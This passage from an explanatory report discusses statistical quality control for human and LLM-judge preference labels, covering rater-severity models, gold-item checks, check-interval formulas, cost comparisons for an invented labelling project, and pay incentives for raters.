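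The researchers conclude that raw averages can lead a developer to choose the wrong system, but it isn't clear how much of the new ranking comes from correcting for rater severity. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a strict rater would have lowered the scores of all 19 sources about equally. A model without rater terms had already moved one system trained on human feedback from third place to second. The researchers also could not estimate a single model that included the sources, so they fitted a separate model to each source, which can put the results on different scales. The paper describes itself as a proof of concept, and the new ranking should be treated as one too.

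Researchers also use Rasch models to study automated judges, which are language models that score text in place of people. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese student essays. Their scores all correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. The study also compared five pairs of older and newer models, such as successive versions of Claude Sonnet, and found that severity differed within every pair, by up to 133 points.

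A fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of those five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100. The tie-rate test above needed 200 anchors because a yes-or-no result carries less information than a score out of 1,000, and human raters vary more from one occasion to the next than many automated judges do. Adjusting the judges' scores using human scores on anchor essays removed the judges' general harshness or leniency, but not each judge's disagreements about individual essays. In one case, the adjustment reduced a false decline of 133 points to almost zero.

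*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limitation. The researchers fitted separate Rasch models to human and automated scores for 1,600 news summaries, and the two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. They then checked which scores were still far from the models' predictions after accounting for severity. On this measure, the correlation between people and automated judges was only about 0.1, so the two mostly had trouble with different cases. Adjusting an automated judge's average score therefore doesn't make the judge a substitute for a person on each item.

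High agreement can also hide problems with the rating scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine language models to rate social media comments on a ten-question scale for hate speech. On the question about violence, the models agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. But the thresholds between its five response options were out of order, a sign that the options didn't work as five increasing steps. In another analysis, the researchers fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at values estimated from human ratings, then estimated only the models' severities and thresholds. This anchor design gives people and models a common zero.

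### Fitting the model to pairs

Most preference labels are comparisons, so the severity term ρ disappears and the other habits in the pair formula matter instead. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) adds one of these habits, consistency, to the Bradley-Terry model by giving each automated judge its own value. The paper proves that the data can determine the scores up to a common shift and the judges' consistency up to a common multiplier. If all the scores are equal, the data can't determine consistency, because a careful judge and a careless one would both choose each answer half the time.

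*Who can we trust?* (2026) uses a similar model, again for automated judges, and compares it with Crowd-BT, a 2013 model that estimates how reliable each judge is. In effect, such models give inconsistent judges less weight. Near a gap of zero, the information in one label is proportional to a², so a rater half as consistent as his colleagues supplies a quarter as much information per label.

These papers rank a limited set of candidates that judges compare repeatedly. In a preference dataset, many answers appear in only one comparison, which is not enough to estimate a separate score for each. The statistician could instead add rater terms to the reward model, which predicts scores from the text and so connects similar answers. The model would learn the shared scores together with each rater's preference for length and for the first position, and the developer would drop the rater terms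 after training.

Comparing labels between raters works best if each rater gets a random share of the response pairs. If a vendor gives all the coding prompts to the same two people, a model fitted to the labels can't separate their taste from what makes a good coding answer unless other raters label some of those prompts too.

### What adjustment cannot recover

A model can correct for a systematic habit, even an extreme one. If a rater has misread the scale and always marks the worse answer as better, the statistician can reverse his labels and lose no information. But if he has been choosing at random, the best option is to give his labels no weight, and the buyer has paid for 500 labels she can't use. Feedback in the first week might have saved most of the following weeks' labels, so the case for leaving raters alone is weakest when raters are careless.

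Adjustment also misses a change that all the raters share. If everyone becomes 5 percentage points more likely to choose the longer answer, no rater's preference for length changes relative to the group. Even a model that links raters' habits from week to week needs a fixed reference to distinguish this shift from a real improvement in long answers. Anchors provide one as long as their answers and instructions stay the same. They can show that the raters' standard has changed, but not whether the old or the new standard is better.

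A statistician who adjusts every rater to the group average also treats the average as correct, which can erase minority opinions as feedback to raters can. The adjustment is at least visible in the code, and the developer can train the model with and without it and compare the results.

### Recalibrating people and automated judges together

Having the same automated judge compare new answers every week may reveal changes that raters share. This check becomes unreliable if a project adjusts the judge to match its raters and also trains the raters to match the judge. *The Eval Rubric Pulled By Two Drift Vectors*, a tianpan.co blog post with no data of its own, describes this as a trap because the raters and the judge will keep agreeing while both drift.

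Suppose the raters and the judge both start out leaning 3 points toward long answers. Each week, the raters drift another 2 points in that direction, and then the project moves both to the midpoint between them. The raters and the judge never differ by more than 2 points, but after ten weeks both lean 13 points toward long answers.

To avoid this, the project can leave one of the two unchanged while it adjusts the other, and test both on anchors with fixed human answers. A frozen judge can be useful even if it is biased, because a change in how often it disagrees with the raters gives the manager a reason to investigate. The change may come from the raters or from new kinds of answers that the judge handles badly. The project also needs continued access to the same version of the judge. In Sunkavalli's study, a provider withdrew access to one of the 12 judges before the work was finished.

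## What each approach costs

Gold items, anchors and expert checks can all improve a dataset, but the buyer pays for them from the same budget as new labels. The cost of a gold item is easy to overlook because the rater is already at work, but he produces no new label while he answers it, and experts must first find a comparison with a clear answer.

The table gives the main costs in the invented project, in units of the price of one label.

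| Cost | Units | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Expert check of one label | 3 | The label stays in the dataset |
| One gold, repeat or anchor item | 1 | It yields no new label |
| Writing one gold item | 18 | Three experts judge each candidate, and half the candidates survive |
| One-hour meeting after an alarm | 50 | The rater misses 12.5 labels and the expert misses 12.5 checks |
| Redoing one rater's week | 500 | The new labels arrive late |
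| Redoing a whole batch | 10,000 | Training waits at least a week |
| One wrong label used in training | 3 | A guess, since the damage is hard to measure |

Dollar prices would add little precision. In 2021, Hettiachchi and colleagues reported that one popular vendor charged $6.12 an hour per worker, or about 49 cents per comparison at the invented project's pace. If the $500,000 contract Lambert describes bought 60,000 labels, each would cost about $8. Tseng and colleagues say subject experts may be "much more expensive" than general workers but give no ratio, so an expert check could easily cost more than three labels.

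The table also shows when to discard a rater's work. If a rater slips from 90% accuracy to 80%, he adds 50 wrong labels a week, which cost 150 units in training. Redoing his 500 labels costs 500 units, so the buyer should correct him and keep the labels. If he guesses at random, he adds 200 wrong labels, which cost 600 units, so redoing the week's labels is cheaper.

### How often to check a rater

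Suppose a manager checks a rater every h weeks and each check costs a. The rater's accuracy shifts s times a week on average, and an undetected shift costs d per week. If every check detects a shift, the shift lasts half an interval on average before the manager finds it. The weekly cost is then

cost per week = a/h + s · d · h/2

Longer intervals save on checks but let shifts last longer. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

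h = √(2a / (s · d))

For one rater in the invented project, suppose s is 0.05, or one slip every twenty weeks, and d is the 150 units above. A check of 60 expert labels takes 180 units and is worth running about every 7 weeks, so a six-week project would end before the first check. A check of ten gold items takes 10 units of rater time and is worth running about every 1.6 weeks.

But ten gold items often miss a slip. If three or more mistakes trigger an alarm, the check catches a fall to 80% only 32% of the time. Let π be the chance that one check catches the slip. The manager then needs 1/π checks on average, and the formulas become

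cost per week = a/h + s · d · h · (1/π − ½)

h = √(a / (s · d · (1/π − ½)))

The ten-item check also flags 7% of raters who haven't slipped. If experts read 50 labels after each alarm, which costs 150 units, false alarms add about 10 units to the average cost of a check. The larger check, which raises an alarm at ten errors in 60 items, has the same false alarm rate and catches 79% of slips.

| Check | Detection | Best interval | Weekly cost per rater |
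|---|---|---|---|
| 60 expert labels | Every slip | 6.9 weeks | 52 |
| 60 expert labels | 79% of slips, with false alarms | 5.7 weeks | 66 |
| 10 gold items | Every slip | 1.6 weeks | 12 |
| 10 gold items | 32% of slips, no false alarms | 0.7 weeks | 28 |
| 10 gold items | 32% of slips, with false alarms | 1.0 weeks | 40 |

Gold items are still cheaper, but by a factor of less than two instead of four. Sharing the cost of writing new items among twenty raters would bring the last figure to about 48.

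The manager will rarely know s, but the formula still works fairly well with a rough estimate. If raters slip four times as often as she thinks, her interval is twice as long as it should be, and her cost is only 25% above the minimum. In 1956, A. J. Duncan published a fuller method, the economic design of control charts. It is used to set the sample size and alarm limit together with the interval, and it includes the costs of false alarms and of finding the cause.

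### The square-root rule

A common rule of thumb is that the number of control questions, such as gold items, should be about the square root of the number of answers a rater gives. For 500 labels, that is about 22 control questions, close to the 5% that Tseng and colleagues recommend. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler derived the rule for numerical estimates, such as prices, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*.

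In their simplest model, each worker has a fixed bias, which the requester estimates from k control questions and subtracts from the worker's other answers. The estimate of the bias has its own error, which shrinks as k grows. But if a worker answers ℓ questions in total, only ℓ − k of them are useful. The average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

and is lowest at k = √(ℓ + 1) − 1, or about 21 for 500 answers. A worker whose random error also has to be estimated needs more control questions, about 36 in the same formula's extended version.

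The rule depends on how the requester uses the answers. If the requester also uses a statistical model to assess workers from their agreement on ordinary questions, far fewer control questions are enough, provided the model is correct. When Liu and colleagues simulated workers with biases that the model did not account for, the best number of control questions rose to almost half of all questions. Even with that many, the model did worse than the simpler method. On real data, the square-root rule worked well for football forecasts but set too few control questions for household prices, though this reduced accuracy only slightly.

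Preference labels differ from these estimates because raters in most projects choose between answers rather than estimate a number. The invented project also collects only one label per comparison, so there is nothing to average across raters. The rule assumes that a worker's bias stays fixed. It requires 55 control questions, or about nine a week, when applied to all 3,000 labels a rater gives in six weeks, but 22 a week when applied to each week separately. Applying it weekly makes sense only if the rater may have changed since the week before.

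### When to test

Requesters on crowdsourcing platforms often make a fixed 10–30% of a worker's questions gold, meaning that the answers are already known. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) instead presents a program that chooses before each question whether to test the worker, assign real work, or replace the worker. It uses the test answers to estimate whether the worker is skilled, and allows for the chance that the worker will stop trying or leave. The program gains one point for each correct answer on real work and loses several for each wrong one (three if the target accuracy is 75%).

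In simulations, the program tested new workers heavily, then gave them about one test question in six. A wrong answer led to more tests. If workers never stopped trying, the best policy was to do all the testing at the start.

Bragg and colleagues then ran the program on three sets of past answers from Mechanical Turk workers, who had matched names in sentences to Wikipedia entries, and compared it with a fixed test of seven questions at the start. On the dataset where the program helped most, it collected 2,656 answers at 90.8% accuracy, while the fixed test led to 2,895 answers at 87.5%. The program scored more than twice as high because the 85% target meant that errors carried a large penalty. It scored 35% higher on the second dataset. On the third, few workers met the target and both methods lost points, but the program lost about a third as many. The program helped less where poor workers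 soon left on their own.

These datasets did not record when workers gave their answers, so the researchers shuffled the order and assumed that nobody lapsed. The real data therefore supports adaptive screening of new workers more than periodic testing of established ones. The one-in-six rate comes from simulated workers who had a 1% chance of lapsing after each question. A rater who lapses once in twenty weeks has a chance of about 0.01% per label and so needs far fewer tests. Bragg and colleagues add that gold questions are suitable only for tasks with objective answers.

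### Three plans for the invented project

A buyer has to pay for checks on all twenty raters, including those who never slip. The next comparison assumes that each week 5% of the raters who are still at 90% accuracy fall to 80%, starting on a Monday, and stay there until someone corrects them. The buyer can choose among three plans:

- **Batch checks alone:** experts read ten labels from each rater every week, for 600 units. Three or more errors lead them to read another 50.
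- **Seeding alone:** each rater answers 25 new gold items a week. Including the cost of writing them, this comes to 950 units. Five or more mistakes lead straight to a meeting.
- **Light seeding:** each rater answers ten new gold items a week, for 380 units. Three or more mistakes lead experts to read 50 of his labels from the finished batch.

Under the first and third plans, the follow-up check always gives the right result, and a rater who has slipped then attends a meeting. A meeting always restores a slipped rater's accuracy. The totals include the damage from undetected slips. For comparison, the table includes a buyer who screens raters once and never checks them again.

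| Project | No checks | Batch checks | Seeding | Light seeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks, 5% slip each week | 2,900 | 7,300 | 7,800 | 6,000 |
| 6 weeks, 20% slip each week | 9,100 | 13,500 | 12,100 | 12,200 |
| 6 weeks, 5% slip, high turnover | 4,200 | 8,800 | 8,900 | 7,400 |
| 26 weeks, 5% slip each week | 36,000 | 34,900 | 34,600 | 29,200 |
| 26 weeks, 20% slip each week | 66,000 | 65,300 | 54,000 | 59,600 |

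None of the plans recovers its cost within six weeks, because the raters all start out accurate and their errors accumulate slowly. Light seeding prevents about 360 wrong labels, and its gold items and follow-up work cost 4,200 units, or about 12 units per wrong label prevented. It would be worthwhile only if each wrong label did at least that much damage. Having experts review ordinary labels costs even more, at 30 units per error found, because only one label in ten is wrong.

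If 5% of raters slip each week, light seeding becomes cheaper than no checks in about the nineteenth week. In a 26-week project, seeding alone becomes cheaper than light seeding once more than about 11% slip each week, because its larger test catches slips sooner. Checks take longer to make up their cost if raters recover on their own or if they seldom slip, like the crowd workers in Hata and colleagues' study.

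In the high-turnover row, we assume that two raters leave every week and half of their replacements start at 80%. This raises every total, but the same plan still has the lowest one. A 100-item entry test would be a better response to turnover than more frequent checks. The buyer would need to test about two applicants per hire, which would take about 200 units of their time, and would recover that time in a little over three weeks.

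Batch checks alone never rank first in the table, but the table counts only mistakes by individual raters, and experts can also catch other problems. The weekly batch check costs 220 units more than light seeding, which is the cost of 73 wrong labels. If it prevents that many additional errors, less than 1% of a batch, it is the cheaper plan. Batch checks also suit small teams, because with fewer than nine raters, having experts read ten labels from each rater costs less than writing ten new gold items a week.

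### Paying raters by results

The table assumes that raters make mistakes equally often whether or not anyone checks their work. Some may put in less effort if they know nobody is checking, and a buyer may get more effort by tying pay to the results of the checks. *How Humans Help LLMs* models a rater who chooses how attentive to be and dislikes both effort and uncertain pay. The company sees only his results on n checked labels. The paper examines how much the company loses compared with an ideal case in which it could observe his attention directly.

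It compares a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. As n grows, the losses shrink in proportion to

threshold bonus: 1 / √(I · n · log n)

linear pay: 1 / (I · n)

where I measures how much one checked label reveals about the rater's attention. If the company bases pay on 150 gold items from the whole project instead of 25 from one week, the loss under linear pay falls to 17% of its earlier level. Under a threshold bonus it falls to only about 33%. No other contract shrinks the loss at a faster rate than linear pay, but the rates don't show which contract is better at a given n.

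The bonus does worse because a rater well above the threshold can relax without much risk. As the test becomes more precise, he can move closer to the threshold, so he always has some chance of losing the bonus through bad luck, and the company has to compensate him for that risk. If he could choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, the threshold bonus would do far better, with a loss that shrinks exponentially. If he didn't mind uncertain pay, linear pay could achieve the ideal result with a single checked label.

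The number of checks needed also depends on their type. Suppose a fully attentive rater matches an expert on 75% of ordinary comparisons and the gold answer on 95% of gold items. At 90% attention, one gold item is about seven and a half times as informative as one expert check, according to the paper's formula for I, so under linear pay the company would need about seven and a half times as many expert checks as gold items for the same loss.

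*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* extends the threshold result to a broader class of quality estimates. It recommends using from a few tens to a hundred gold items, because annotators can learn to recognize a smaller set. Its experiment compared types of test item rather than pay schemes, so it provides no direct evidence that a bonus increases effort.

Experiments on pay have had mixed results. In the face-marking study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, neither a bonus after the task nor extra pay for harder images improved quality. Adding warnings and bonuses to regular feedback on gold items did improve quality more than feedback alone. The study's review of earlier work suggests that pay makes more difference when extra time or effort can improve the result. Extra effort probably helps more when comparing two long answers than when answering a simple question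 about a picture.

Tseng and colleagues say that paying a vendor per item may encourage speed, while a flat rate with quality targets may encourage better work. But a quality target rewards whatever the check measures, so if the check uses repeat items, it also rewards raters who answer from a fixed habit.

### Automated judges as a cheaper check

An automated judge can read every label, while an expert can read only a few. If a judgment costs a hundredth as much as a label, checking a whole batch costs 100 units. In Cheems, 26–32% of the judgments by GPT-4o, now an old model, conflicted with the final rankings, so this example assumes that the judge is right 70% of the time.

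If the judge's errors are unrelated to the rater's, a rater with 90% accuracy agrees with the judge on 66% of comparisons, and one with 80% accuracy agrees on 62%. The difference is small, but the manager can measure it across all 500 of the rater's weekly labels. With a false alarm rate of 7%, she would detect the drop in accuracy about 66% of the time, twice as often as with ten gold items, using half as much rater time.

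The result reverses if the judge shares the rater's new bias. Suppose the rater wrongly chooses the longer answer in 50 comparisons where the shorter one is better, and the judge makes the same mistake in 70% of them. The rater's match rate then rises by 4 percentage points instead of falling by 4, so he would appear to the manager to have improved.

Experts can find such shared errors only if they read some labels that the judge approved as well as those it rejected. A random sample of 200 labels costs 600 units and estimates the judge's accuracy to within about six percentage points. Because each batch may contain answers from a newer model, the buyer may need a new sample every week, which would cost as much as the weekly batch check. Reusing a fixed set of anchors with expert labels is cheaper, but it detects only changes in the judge, not its errors on new kinds of answers.

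A buyer who already pays for weekly batch checks can use the same 200 expert labels to test the judge, which then adds only 100 units a week to the cost. Experts can use the judge's results to find raters who need a closer look, while still using the random sample to measure the batch.

Automated models can also reduce the cost of writing gold items. If a reward model proposes comparisons on which it is confident, and this raises the share that experts accept from 50% to 90%, the cost per gold item falls from 18 units to 10. However, these items may share the model's biases or be too easy.
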